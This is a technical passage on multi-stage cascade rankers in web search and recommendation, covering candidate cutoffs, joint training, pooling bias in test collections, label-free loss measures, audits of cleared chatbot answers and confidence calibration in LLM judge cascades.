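The engine has to use information it already has, such as how rare a query's words are, to predict how many candidates the query needs. *Joint Optimization of Cascade Ranking Models* (Gallagher, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites 2016 work on such predictions by Culpepper, Clarke and Lin. It makes sense to aim high, because a prediction that is too low loses pages permanently, while one that is too high only wastes time. In the example, a predictor that always gave twice the necessary number would still pass on only 690 candidates on average, about a third of 2,000.

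A predictor also needs training examples. One way to get them is to run the late stage on very long lists and record the smallest k that leaves the top ten almost unchanged. This needs no human labels, but it treats the late stage's ranking as correct, much as multiple-instance pruning treats the final face classifier's output as correct.

Gallagher and colleagues suggest that per-query cutoffs could improve their cascade, but they leave this for future work. The cascades described below all use fixed cutoffs.

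### Feature costs and cutoffs in the 2017 cascade

Chen and colleagues looked for good combinations of features and cutoffs on Gov2, a collection of US government web pages, using 150 queries. BM25 supplied 5,000 candidates for each query. They measured how long each feature took to compute per document, relative to the fastest feature.

| Kind of feature | Number of features | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
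| Statistics about the query's single words | 159 | 1 |
| The score from the first search | 1 | 1 |
| Statistics about the query's word pairs | 147 | 100 |
| Properties of the page alone | 9 | 500 |
| Match between the page and single words | 107 | 2,000 |
| Match between the page and word pairs | 2 | 8,000 |

The 107 features that match single words account for 86 per cent of the total. The query statistics account for so little because the engine computes them once per query, and Chen and colleagues divide that computation among all the candidates. But these statistics are the same for every page, so a ranker that adds up weighted features can't use them to put one page above another. A ranker made of decision trees can use them, for example by relying on different page features for long and short queries.

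They used the penalty on feature computation described earlier, with a separate weight λ for each stage. They tried more than 200 random combinations of λ values and cutoffs for each number of stages from two to five. For each number of stages, the table gives the combination that did best on validation data among those that used no more than about half as much computation as the full model. It also includes an earlier three-stage cascade with the conventional cutoffs of 1,000 and 100.

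| Ranker | Documents passed on | NDCG, top 10 | NDCG, top 20 | Cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | – | 0.381 | 0.381 | – |
| 2011 cascade, rebuilt | – | 0.418 | 0.413 | 1,249 |
| Two stages | 400 | 0.451 | 0.448 | 18,297 |
| Three stages, conventional cutoffs | 1,000, 100 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 4,717 |
| Three stages | 2,500, 700 | 0.449 | 0.450 | 110,473 |
| Four stages | 3,000, 2,000, 700 | 0.445 | 0.444 | 106,465 |
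| Five stages | 2,000, 800, 500, 80 | 0.434 | 0.441 | 80,612 |
| Full model on all candidates | – | 0.469 | 0.459 | 213,482 |

The cascade with conventional cutoffs uses about 2 per cent as much computation as the full model, and its NDCG is 0.025 lower for the top ten and 0.008 lower for the top 20. The three-stage cascade with longer candidate lists uses 23 times as much computation as the conventional one, and its ranking was not detectably better on the 150 test queries. The two cascades also use different features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of passing on more candidates. Still, nothing in the table suggests that passing on thousands of documents was worth the extra computation.

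One cascade chose features by their importance per unit of computation. It used only 11 units per candidate, and its NDCG for the top ten results, 0.432, was higher than that of the 2011 cascade, which used over a hundred times as much computation.

Chen and colleagues also gave the selected features to tree-based rankers. On Gov2, a tree-based cascade had an NDCG of only 0.433 for the top ten at a cost of 129,529. They found that the settings tuned for the full tree model didn't suit the cascade. Trees did better on a Yahoo dataset, where the best cascade scored 0.735 on the same measure and the full model scored 0.777 at about three times the cost. All these tests were offline, on stored queries with human relevance labels.

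### Trading features against depth

A better early stage can pass on fewer documents, but it needs more features. *Cost efficiency trade offs for neural cascade rankers in web search*, a 2025 study from Amazon, measured this trade-off by testing a grid of values for the number of first-stage features and the number of documents passed on. The first stage is a neural network with 16 units in its hidden layer, and the second is a neural network with 256. The following results are for a larger version of the Yahoo data and are relative to running the second network on every document.

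| First-stage features (of 700) | Documents passed on | Feature cost saved | Loss in NDCG, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 | 30.4% | 0.27% |
| 50 | 17 | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| 130 | 13 | 38.0% | 0.24% |
| 240 | 12 | 26.6% | 0.16% |

With 30 features, the first stage has to pass on a long list to keep the good pages. With 240, it can pass on half as many documents, but computing its features offsets much of the saving. A number of features in between saves the most computation. The lists average only 24 documents, so even the best setting passes on most of a typical list.

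Two other datasets have longer lists. On Istella, with about 340 documents per query, the cascade passed on 30 and saved 58 per cent of the cost for a 0.34 per cent drop in NDCG. On Microsoft's data, with about 123 per query, it passed on 12 and saved only 16 per cent, for a 0.57 per cent drop. For the saving to be this small when only a tenth of the documents were passed on, the first stage's 30 features must have made up about four fifths of the total feature cost. The researchers had chosen features by importance, without considering cost, and they name cost-aware selection as a next step. They also had to estimate the feature costs for both datasets, because only Yahoo publishes them.

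### When a longer list makes the results worse

It is natural to assume that a good late stage always benefits from more candidates, if there is time to score them. But when it scores each document independently, a relevant page's final place is

1 + the number of other candidates with a higher late-stage score

Adding candidates can increase this number but never lower it, so it can't help a relevant page that is already on the list. It helps only by bringing in relevant pages that were missing. These become rarer further down the early ranking, while irrelevant pages are almost unlimited.

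Suppose the late stage mistakenly scores one irrelevant page in 200 above the best page. On average, 0.5 irrelevant pages will then rank above the best page in a list of 100 candidates, 5 in a list of 1,000, and 50 in a list of 10,000. The best page is still in the top ten with 1,000 candidates, but not with 10,000. Face detectors have the same difficulty because few of the windows they check contain a face. A more accurate late stage can handle a longer list, but once the list contains every relevant page, adding candidates can only make the ranking worse.

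In *When Rerankers Work Together*, Chen, Hou and Rui (2026) tested cascades on a task where this effect is easy to see. They used 870 test cases from NoLiMa, a benchmark for language models. Each case has a question and a text of about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A sentence in the text contains the evidence for the answer but shares almost no words with the question. A ranker or cascade may keep up to 30 per cent of the text, and Gemma 3, an open-weight language model from Google, answers from what remains. Gemma answered 22 per cent of the questions correctly when given the full text and 95 per cent when given only the evidence.

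Their first stage uses little compute. It represents the question and each sentence as a list of numbers, and a small network trained on relevance labels compares the two lists. The lists for the sentences can be calculated in advance and stored. One of their late stages, ColBERTv2, compares the question and the sentence token by token. The next table shows the results as the first stage passed more sentences to ColBERTv2.

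| Share of sentences ColBERTv2 scores | Cases where the evidence survived | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (first stage alone) | 86.1% | 31.5% |
| 50% | 91.5% | 34.1% |
| 70% | 86.7% | 33.1% |
| 100% (ColBERTv2 alone) | 79.0% | 29.5% |

Passing on half of the sentences worked better than using either ranker alone. Passing on 70 per cent instead of 50 kept the evidence in 42 fewer of the 870 cases, even though a longer list can't contain less evidence. The extra sentences must have included some that ColBERTv2 scored too highly.

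### How a cheap stage protects a better one

An early stage can improve the result even if it is less accurate than the late stage, as long as it makes different mistakes. In the invented example below, a system is allowed to keep two of six sentences, and sentence C contains the evidence.

| Sentence | Place in the early ranking | Place in the late ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 5 |
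| C (evidence) | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 6 |
| E | 5 | 2 |
| F | 6 | 1 |

The early ranker alone would keep sentences A and B, and the late ranker alone would keep F and E, so either would lose the evidence, which is in C. If the early ranker passes only its top three sentences (A, B and C) to the late ranker, the late ranker puts C first and the evidence is kept. If it passes all six, the late ranker keeps F and E, and the evidence is lost.

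The experiment includes a real case of this kind. On its own, MiniLM, a small general-purpose text encoder used without further training, kept the evidence in 72.2 per cent of cases, fewer than ColBERTv2's 79.0 per cent. Using MiniLM to remove half of the sentences before ColBERTv2 raised the figure to 81.5 per cent. Removing half at random lowered it to 47.0 per cent, so shortening the list isn't enough. Filtering with BM25 also lowered it, to 58.1 per cent, as expected on a task designed to defeat word matching.

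The best-known type of late stage in the experiment is a cross-encoder, which processes the question and a sentence together. It also did better with an early stage in front of it, but for a different reason. Adding the trained first stage raised the share of correct answers from 21.5 to 28.5 per cent and made selection 1.58 times faster. Judging by the rates that Chen, Hou and Rui report, the cascade kept the evidence in 194 of the 429 cases where the cross-encoder alone had lost it, and lost it in only four of the 441 where the cross-encoder had kept it.

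The first stage alone, however, led to 31.5 per cent correct answers. It was better than the cross-encoder at this task, and adding the cross-encoder after it made the results worse. An engineer who compared the cascade only with the existing cross-encoder would see a clear improvement and miss the better option of removing the last stage. A cascade therefore needs to be tested with each stage removed in turn.

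The results also depend on the task and on the model that writes the answers. With Provence, another late stage, the cascade and the first stage alone were about equally good when Gemma answered. When Llama 3.1 answered, the first stage alone was better, with 26.6 per cent correct against 21.8 for the cascade. On 600 questions from a second dataset, the first stage improved Provence's results but made no significant difference to the cross-encoder's. These tests show that a late stage can get worse with more candidates, even when there is no limit on computation. They don't show how long a web search engine's candidate lists should be, because they are offline tests on text selection with a generous final cut of 30 per cent or more.

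### A smooth replacement for the cut

The stages in these experiments were trained separately. Training an early ranker separately can improve the order of documents that will all be passed on, which makes no difference to the late stage. Only the order of documents near the cutoff affects which ones the late stage receives. Joint training instead adjusts every stage to improve the final ranking.

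The obstacle is the cut itself. Neural networks and similar models learn from gradients, which measure how much the final error would change if a score changed slightly. Let h₁ be a document's score in the first stage and κ the score of the k-th document. The hard cut is a step function:

I = 1 if h₁ ≥ κ, and 0 otherwise

A small change in h₁ usually leaves I the same, so the gradient of I is zero except at the cutoff, where I jumps and the gradient is infinite. Neither value can be used to correct the early stage when it narrowly rejects a good document.

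Gallagher and colleagues replace the step during training with a logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

I = 1 / (1 + e^(−(h₁ − κ)/σ))

The value of I now measures how far a document counts as passed on. The designer chooses σ, which controls how gradual the change is. With a cutoff of 2, the function gives these values:

| First-stage score | Hard cut | Smooth cut, σ = 0.5 | Smooth cut, σ = 0.1 |
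|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 2.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 1.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

In a cascade with two stages, a document's final score H can then mix its first-stage score with its second-stage score h₂:

H = (1 − I)·h₁ + I·h₂

The effect of a small change in h₁ on the final score is

(1 − I) + (h₂ − h₁)·I·(1 − I)/σ

Suppose a relevant page scores 1.9 in the first stage, just below the cutoff of 2, and the second stage would give it 4. With σ = 0.5, the first term is 0.55 and the second is 2.1 × 0.495, or about 1.04. A small increase in the first-stage score therefore raises the final score by 1.59 times that increase. Most of this effect comes from the better chance of reaching the second stage, which a hard cut would leave out. The factor I·(1 − I) is largest at the cutoff, so training concentrates on documents that score close to it.

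The second stage has to score rejected documents during training, which takes extra computation. In use, the cascade goes back to the hard cut, so it still saves computation.

Gallagher and colleagues applied this to cascades of boosted trees. Each new tree gives more weight to documents with a larger effect on the final ranking, and each stage tracks which features earlier stages have already computed, because reusing them takes no extra computation. They also tried scoring each document by the sum or the highest of its scores from all the stages it reached, but using only the latest score, as in the formula above, gave the best overall balance between computation and quality.

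### Did joint training help?

The next table compares the joint cascade with other rankers on the Yahoo data and on 10,000 queries from a retired version of Microsoft's Bing. For Yahoo, the joint cascade had three stages and passed on ten documents, then five. For Microsoft, it had four stages and passed on 40, then 20, then ten.

| Ranker | Yahoo: NDCG, top 5 | Yahoo: cost | Microsoft: NDCG, top 5 | Microsoft: cost |
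|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, ignoring cost | 0.742 | 16,517 | 0.471 | 3,382 |
| One stage, trained to limit cost | 0.721 | 4,793 | 0.464 | 3,238 |
| Cascade, stages trained separately | 0.685 | 4,951 | 0.262 | 2,951 |
| Cascade, stages trained jointly | 0.728 | 4,751 | 0.465 | 1,728 |

On Yahoo's data, the joint cascade ranked slightly better than the computation-limited single stage while using about the same amount of computation. On Microsoft's data, it ranked about equally well with 47 per cent less computation. Microsoft's lists are longer, with about 120 documents per query compared with Yahoo's 24, so a cascade has more to discard.

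The comparison with separate training shows a much larger difference but is less convincing, because the separately trained cascade follows the 2017 method and so also selects features and builds its trees differently. On Microsoft's data, its NDCG was barely above BM25's 0.257, although it used 122 of the 136 features. A result that poor suggests a problem beyond separate training. Training the same cascade both ways would have isolated the effect of joint training.

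The Amazon researchers made that comparison with their two neural networks and found no clear benefit from joint training. Separate training was often more stable and sometimes slightly better. They handled the cut differently, using the straight-through estimator, which applies the hard cut when computing scores but ignores it when computing gradients, so the gradients reach the first stage unchanged. This gives the first stage some information from the second, but nothing about how close a document was to the cutoff. Their Yahoo lists were also so short that the first stage passed on most documents, which leaves little for joint training to improve.

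The two studies' findings can both be true. Joint training with a smooth cut may help when a cascade discards most of a long list, and the straight-through method may add little when the cascade discards a few documents. Both studies were offline, and neither tested the other's method.

### Giving early scores to late stages

A simpler way to connect the stages is to pass on the early scores along with the documents. The experiments with ColBERTv2 suggest that these scores can help even when the later ranker is better, since the two rankers made different mistakes. Standard re-rankers ignore the early scores, on the reasonable assumption that a better model makes them redundant.

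One method needs no training at all. Reciprocal rank fusion combines a document's places in the two rankings, r₁ and r₂:

score = 1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂)

A sentence ranked 2nd in the early ranking and 40th in the late one scores 0.0261, almost the same as the 0.0265 for a sentence ranked 30th and 5th. When Chen, Hou and Rui combined the rankings of their first stage and ColBERTv2 in this way, they kept the evidence in 92.3 per cent of cases, compared with 91.5 per cent using ColBERTv2's order alone. The share of correct answers stayed the same.

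In *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a trained re-ranker the scores from an earlier stage. Recommender systems choose items such as films or videos for a user, and many work in stages, as search engines do. In their tests, a simple model selected 50 items and a re-ranker chose the best six. The table shows NDCG for those six, multiplied by 100, for a re-ranker called PRM.

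| How PRM uses the early scores | Films | Short videos | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 72.9 | 55.9 | 76.9 |
| As an extra input | 76.7 | 67.6 | 78.0 |
| As weights on the items | 76.7 | 66.9 | 82.2 |
| With noise training | 77.1 | 70.2 | 83.5 |

The last row is their own method, which treats an early score as a noisy measurement of what the user wants. During training, it creates additional early scores from the user's actual response z, which is 1 for an item the user chose and 0 for any other:

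x′ = (1 − λ)·z + λ·ε

Here ε is random noise and λ is its share of the score. With λ = 0.4, a chosen item with noise of 0.2 scores 0.68, and an ignored item with noise of 0.9 scores 0.36. The re-ranker is trained to recover the user's response from these scores, so it learns how much weight to give an early score. Later in training, a small network replaces the random noise and produces scores that are difficult for the re-ranker but close to the real distribution of early scores.

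On all three datasets, the better of the two simple methods achieved at least four fifths of the improvement. An engineer could therefore get most of the benefit by adding one number per item to the re-ranker's inputs. These figures come from offline tests. Mao and colleagues also ran an A/B test in an industrial recommender, comparing two versions of the system on randomly chosen live users.

### Aligning stages that see different candidates

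Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *UniRec* that giving an early stage the same scoring rule as the late stage is not the best way to align it with the late stage's order. They work at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company whose recommender runs a light ranking stage on about 500 videos and then a heavier one on those that pass. Each stage predicts several responses, such as a click or a like, and combines the predictions into one score.

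They fixed the late stage's rule as

1.5 × click + 2.0 × like + 3.0 × long view

and tried thousands of weightings for the early stage on 10,000 user requests. The weights that made the early order agree best with the late one were not 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0. The two stages use different prediction models and see different candidates. If the early model predicts likes poorly, for example, giving them a smaller weight may bring its order closer to that of the late stage.

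UniRec therefore trains two separate scoring rules together. They share part of their internal representation of users and videos, and each learns from predictions and user responses at its own stage. The early rule also learns from pairs of videos that reached the late stage, through a RankNet penalty that uses the late stage's order in place of human labels. This transfers only the order, so the early rule can reach the same order with different weights. The late stage doesn't score videos that the early stage rejected, so the penalty can't include them.

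In an offline test on public data from Kuaishou, the two stages put about 80 per cent of video pairs in the same order, compared with 76 per cent for an earlier method that trained only the early stage to match the late one. The improvement was mostly in the order of the videos passed on, since 99.3 per cent of the late stage's top ten videos passed the early cut, compared with 99.1 per cent under the earlier method. When Kong and colleagues multiplied the weight of the alignment penalty by five, the final ranking became less accurate because the early stage's performance on its own objective fell too far.

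Joint training also made a shared bias worse. Long videos collect more watch time because they are long, so both stages could reduce their training errors by promoting long videos in general. Without a correction, the system recommended 25 per cent more videos of at least five minutes than before. Kong and colleagues added a term that compares each video only with others of similar length, which reduced the increase to 3.2 per cent.

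They then tested UniRec on 5 per cent of Kuaishou's live traffic for nine weeks. In the final week, total watch time was 0.675 per cent higher than with the existing system, and the number of active users was 0.189 per cent higher. Kuaishou has since adopted UniRec for all users. The gains are small, but they were measured on real users of a service with more than 100 million daily users, so they are stronger evidence of practical value than an offline score. The test replaced the scoring rules of both stages at once, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from training the stages together and how much from better rules at each stage.

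## How to find the errors that early stages hide

Suppose a developer uses a cheap model to screen 100,000 chatbot answers, of which 1,000 are bad. The model flags 10,000 answers, including 950 of the bad ones, and clears the other 90,000. A person reads the flagged answers and confirms the 950, so the developer learns that about one flag in ten was right. But nobody reads the cleared answers, so the developer doesn't know that 50 of them are bad, and the records would look the same if none or 5,000 of them were.

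In any cascade with early rejection, later stages expose an early stage's false positives by rejecting them, but they never check the cases it discards. The whole cascade's detection rate can't exceed that of its early stages, yet engineers can't calculate the early stages' rate from the cascade's normal output. To measure it, they have to examine cases that the cascade would have discarded.

### Labelled images and pooled judgments

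Face detection researchers could use fully labelled test images. The MIT+CMU set has a label for every face, so any window that doesn't match a label is a non-face. Researchers can find the faces a detector missed by comparing its output with the labels, then trace which stage rejected each one. Labelling takes little work because a person can find every face in a typical photograph within seconds.

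Nobody can find every relevant document in a large collection that way. The first test collections for search did have complete judgments, but only because they were small. Since 1992, researchers have built much larger ones through TREC, an annual series of workshops at which many groups run their search systems on the same documents and topics. TREC uses a method called pooling:

1. Each system returns a ranked list of documents for each topic.
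2. The organizers merge the top documents from many of these lists into a pool.
3. A human assessor judges every document in the pool.
4. Every document outside the pool counts as irrelevant.

The collection from the eighth workshop, TREC-8, has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, so judging every document for every topic would have required about 26 million judgments. The organizers pooled the top 100 documents from each of 71 sets of results, which left 86,830 pairs of document and topic to judge, or about 0.3 per cent of the total.

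A pool has the same weakness as the first stage of a cascade. If none of the pooled systems ranks a relevant document near the top, nobody judges it. A new system that later finds this document is scored as if it had made a mistake.

*Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes a system tested on a collection of about a million news stories from 2005. The system built its queries from 250 words that were common in relevant documents from an older collection, rather than from the words in the topic's title. It contributed 2,750 documents to the pool, and about 405 of them were relevant documents that no other system had contributed. If the system had been invented a year later, those 405 documents would not have been judged, and its score would have been 0.202 instead of 0.266. The score is mean average precision, which rewards a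 system for placing relevant documents early and counts each one it misses as zero.

The cause was the size of the collection. Most search systems rank documents that contain the title words first. Suppose the pool takes 55 documents from each system, and 40 documents in the collection contain all the title words. The other 15 places go to documents that use different words. In a collection twice as large, 80 documents might contain the title words, and they would fill all 55 places. Buckley and colleagues therefore describe such pools as biased towards relevant documents that contain the title words. A first stage that matches words has the same bias, so these judgments would tend to omit the pages it loses, such as the page that says "insect" instead of "wasp".

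To check for this bias, researchers remove the relevant documents that only one group contributed and see how far that group's scores fall. In TREC-8, the average change was 0.8 per cent, less than the effect of using different assessors. However, this check can only remove documents that some system found, so it detects nothing if all the systems work alike and find much the same documents.

Neural search systems were a more demanding test, because they don't depend on exact word matches. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) reported some evidence from a 2017 TREC task that neural systems were more likely than traditional ones to find relevant documents that no other system had found. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022), Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin retested the TREC-8 collection with three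 neural systems, two word-matching ones and 52 sets of old results that had not contributed to the original pool. These added 3,842 unjudged documents, and new assessors found only 158 of them relevant. The order of all 134 sets of results hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

Voorhees and colleagues credit the deep pools and the variety of systems, including some with searches refined by hand. Pooling evidently allows fair comparisons between systems under those conditions. But measuring what a first stage loses is harder, because it requires knowing how many relevant documents there are. If every system misses the same relevant documents, the comparison may still be fair, but each system's measured recall will be too high.

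LLM judges have made it practical to judge new documents as they turn up. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) compared 11 search systems on four datasets, using GPT-4.1 to judge every document that any system returned in its top 100. They then imitated the older practice by marking as irrelevant the documents that only one family of systems had found. This reversed the order of 19 pairs of systems, and judging those documents restored the original order.

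Their method still can't detect a relevant document that none of the 11 systems returns. It also depends on the judge. When systems are ranked by NDCG, GPT-4.1's judgments put 78 to 91 per cent of system pairs in the same order as human judgments do, depending on the dataset. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) warns that when the same LLM both ranks documents and judges them, it may confirm its own decisions.

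A random sample can include documents that no system ranked highly. *A Comparison of Pooled and Sampled Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2007) describes a 2006 TREC task that used such a sample to measure how incomplete and how biased a pool of judged documents was. Assessors first judged a small pool, and the results guided the random sampling of further documents. The systems ranked somewhat differently under the two sets of judgments.

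### Comparing the final list with and without the filter

Engineers can measure some of the harm done by an early stage without human labels. They run the late stage twice, once on the candidates the early stage passes on and once on a much larger set, and compare the two final lists. The second run may be far too slow for a live search, but that doesn't matter in a test.

Clarke, Culpepper and Moffat (2016), in *Assessing efficiency–effectiveness tradeoffs in multi-stage retrieval systems without using relevance judgments*, made this comparison with a measure called maximized effectiveness difference, or MED. It is the largest difference between the two lists' scores that any set of relevance labels could produce:

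MED = max |score(full list) − score(filtered list)|, over all possible labels

The score can be any of several standard ranking measures. One of the simplest is rank-biased precision, which adds up a weight for every relevant page. The page in position j has the weight

w_j = (1 − p) · p^(j − 1)

where p is a constant between 0 and 1 that controls how fast the weights fall. In the following example, p is 0.8 and the early stage has lost page C.

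| Page | Weight in the full list | Weight in the filtered list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0 |
| B | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0 |
| C | 0.128 | 0 | 0.128 |
| D | 0.102 | 0.128 | −0.026 |
| E | 0.082 | 0.102 | −0.020 |
| F | 0.066 | 0.082 | −0.016 |

The loss is greatest if C is relevant and none of the pages below it are. The filtered list then scores 0.128 less than the full one, so MED is 0.128. If D and E are relevant too, they move up when C disappears and make up for part of the loss. The loss can't exceed 0.128, however a human assessor would judge these pages.

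If the late stage scores each page separately, the surviving pages keep their order and can only move up. MED is then the sum of the lost pages' position weights. Losing the first page gives 0.2 and losing the tenth gives 0.027, so losses near the top count for more.

MED measures the worst-case loss, and the real loss is often much smaller. *Dynamic Trade-Off Prediction in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems* (Culpepper, Clarke and Lin, 2016) reproduces a test with 50 TREC queries, human labels and 31 different first stages. MED values below 0.05 came with no practical loss in measured quality. The 0.05 threshold comes from one late stage and one set of queries, so an engineer would want to check it before using it elsewhere.

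Because MED needs no labels, researchers can calculate it for tens of thousands of queries instead of the few hundred that typically have human judgments. They can also use it to find the queries that a filter might harm most, which an average would hide. Culpepper and colleagues used it to train a program that chooses the number of candidates for each query. They report efficiency gains of 50 per cent or more without a significant loss of quality.

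However, MED can't detect a poor late stage. If the late stage puts an excellent page in 900th place, losing that page hardly changes the final list, and MED is close to zero. Multiple-instance pruning depends on the final model in the same way. A high MED also doesn't prove that the filter did harm. In the experiments with ColBERTv2, removing half of the sentences improved the results, and MED would have counted the change as a possible loss.

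The larger set is also limited, because in practice it consists of documents that a simple search can find, such as those that share words with the query. A page that shares no words with the query is missing from both lists, so its absence doesn't affect MED.

### Late stages that never saw the rejected cases

Running the late stage on discarded cases also assumes that it can judge them. It may not be able to if all its training examples passed the early stages. Statisticians call this sample selection bias, which arises when the examples used to train or test a model are selected in a way that makes them differ from the cases it will later judge.

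Suppose a first stage sends a page to the next stage if it matches many of the query's words or has many links from other sites. The table below uses invented numbers to show the share of good pages in each group.

| Word matches | Links | Good pages | Reaches the late stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Many | 40% | Yes |
| Many | Few | 40% | Yes |
| Few | Many | 40% | Yes |
| Few | Few | 1% | No |

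In the three groups that reach the late stage, neither word matches nor links make any difference to the share of good pages. A model trained on these pages would learn to ignore both. If an engineer ran it on the fourth group, it would predict that 40 per cent of the pages were good, when only 1 per cent are. This error does no harm as long as the first stage keeps removing that group, but it matters when someone loosens or replaces the first stage, or uses the late stage to check the pages that the first stage discarded.

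Recommender systems are especially prone to this because much of their training data comes from users, who can respond only to the videos they see. Kong and colleagues note that these are a small fraction of the candidates, so they use the responses only to supplement the prediction models' scores as training data. Their early stage trains on all the candidates, but the late stage trains only on videos that reached it.

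The smooth cut that Gallagher and colleagues use in joint training partly solves this problem. They point out that a hard cut puts each document in only one stage's training data, so every stage trains on fewer documents than it should. With a smooth cut, the late stage also trains on rejected documents, each weighted by how close it came to passing. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, the page just below the cutoff has a weight of 0.45, while a page three points below it would have a weight of 0.002. The late stage therefore learns a good deal about near misses but almost nothing about documents far below the cutoff.

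The experiment doesn't show how much of the joint cascade's 47 per cent saving on Microsoft's data came from training on rejected documents. Training on those documents also requires labels for them, which the research datasets include but a running search engine usually lacks.

Researchers can also choose a training set that favours some cases. Bourdev and Brandt used weighted sampling to choose the non-faces for their soft cascade, so that hard ones were over-represented. A plain random sample would have contained mostly easy ones.

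Weighted sampling can avoid selection bias if every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Each selected case is then weighted by 1 divided by that chance. If a program selects one in ten of the hard non-faces and one in 1,000 of the easy ones, each hard example stands for ten windows and each easy one for 1,000. The weighted sample has the right balance on average, even if most of its examples are hard. Weighting can't correct for cases that a first stage discards, because they have no chance of reaching the next stage.

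### Auditing cleared answers

The developer with 90,000 cleared answers could use the same principle to look for the 50 bad ones. The simplest audit is to have a person read 1,000 cleared answers chosen at random. Each bad answer has a chance of 1,000/90,000, or 1.1 per cent, of being in the sample. The chance that the sample contains none of the 50 is about

(1 − 1,000/90,000)⁵⁰ = 0.57

So the audit will probably find nothing wrong. The developer may feel reassured, but a clean audit of this size is weak evidence. If a share q of the cleared answers is bad, the chance that n random ones are all good is roughly

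(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ e^(−qn)

This probability falls to 5 per cent when qn is about 3. So if the developer finds no bad answers, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that q is at most 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With n = 1,000, the limit is 0.3 per cent, or 270 of the 90,000 answers. The first stage caught 950 bad answers, so its detection rate could be from 78 per cent (950 out of 1,220) to 100 per cent. If the audit finds one bad answer instead, the best estimate is 90 misses and the 95 per cent upper limit rises to about 430.

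Reading more answers only slowly raises the chance of finding at least one of the 50. For a 95 per cent chance, the person would have to read about 5,200 answers, more than half as many as the first stage flagged.

Most screening models give each answer a score, and it is usually better to use those scores to choose which answers to audit. Many of the misses will probably lie just below the threshold for a flag. Suppose 9,000 of the cleared answers scored close to the threshold and contain 40 of the bad ones, while the other 81,000 scored far below it and contain ten. The next table compares three ways of dividing an audit of 1,000 answers between the two groups. The standard error is the typical distance between the audit's estimate of the number of bad answers and the true total of 50.

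| Near the threshold | Far from it | Chance of finding a bad answer near the threshold | Standard error of the estimate | Limit on far misses if none are found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 36% | 67 | 270 |
| 500 | 500 | 90% | 48 | 486 |
| 800 | 200 | 98% | 67 | 1,215 |

The first row matches the proportions of a plain random sample. An equal split is much more likely to find a bad answer near the threshold, and it gives a better estimate of the total number of bad answers if the developer weights the results. Each answer read from the near group represents 18 answers (9,000/500), and each one from the far group represents 162 (81,000/500). If the audit finds two bad answers in the near group and none in the far group, the estimate is 2 × 18 = 36. Without the weights, the estimate would be 180 (2/1,000 × 90,000).

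Moving still more of the audit towards the threshold makes the estimate worse again. If only 200 of the audited answers come from the far group, each represents 405 answers. The audit will usually include none of the ten bad answers there, and each one it does include adds 405 to the estimate. Even with the equal split, the standard error is almost as large as the number of misses. An audit of 1,000 answers can therefore reveal many hundreds of misses, but it can't count 50 accurately.

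The bad answers far from the threshold are the first stage's confident errors. An answer that cites an invented medical study in a calm, professional tone may get the same score as a sound one. Neither sampling near the threshold nor slightly lowering it will find that answer. If the first stage tends to miss invented references, there could be far more than ten such answers, and its scores wouldn't show it. Part of the audit therefore has to be a random sample of the answers that look safest. A labelled calibration set used to test the judges needs such answers too.

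These calculations assume that whoever reads the sample recognizes every bad answer. If the reader recognizes only a share s of them, the limit after a clean audit becomes 3/(s·n). At s = 0.5, the 1,000 clean answers from the simple random audit would put the limit at 540 misses instead of 270. Using the cascade's own strong judge for the audit saves a person's time, but the audit will then miss any bad answer that both judges misread. The developer can estimate s by mixing known bad answers into the sample, as long as they resemble the ones the first stage tends to miss.

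## How judge cascades compare with the two precedents

A judge cascade that grades answers doesn't discard any of them, so its designer can compare the verdicts accepted at each stage with human labels and use the comparison to set the thresholds. Jung and colleagues' Cascaded Selective Evaluation is a full design of this kind. Its judges are Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, then GPT-3.5 and finally GPT-4. Later judges are much stronger, but the method for setting thresholds works with any judge.

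### Confidence from simulated annotators

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability that a judge assigns to its own verdict. Jung and colleagues found that this measure greatly overestimates how often people will agree with the verdict, even with GPT-4 as the judge. Asking the judge to state its confidence as a number worked no better.

Their replacement, simulated annotators, imitates a panel of people. The prompt contains up to five example pairs with one person's preferences, and the judge predicts which answer that person would prefer in a new pair. The judge then repeats this with examples from other people, usually five in all. If p_j(y) is the probability of verdict y after the examples from person j, the confidence is the highest average over the N people:

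c(x) = max over y of (1/N) · [p₁(y) + … + p_N(y)]

Suppose the five simulated annotators prefer the first summary with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30. The confidence is the average, 0.68, although a single prompt might have given 0.95.

The table compares the two measures on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and how often people agree with the verdicts. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen verdict people agree with has higher confidence than a randomly chosen one they disagree with. Random confidence scores would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

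| Judge | Calibration error, one prompt | Calibration error, simulated annotators | AUROC, one prompt | AUROC, simulated annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.217 | 0.095 | 0.642 | 0.723 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.293 | 0.058 | 0.581 | 0.632 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.374 | 0.075 | 0.457 | 0.632 |

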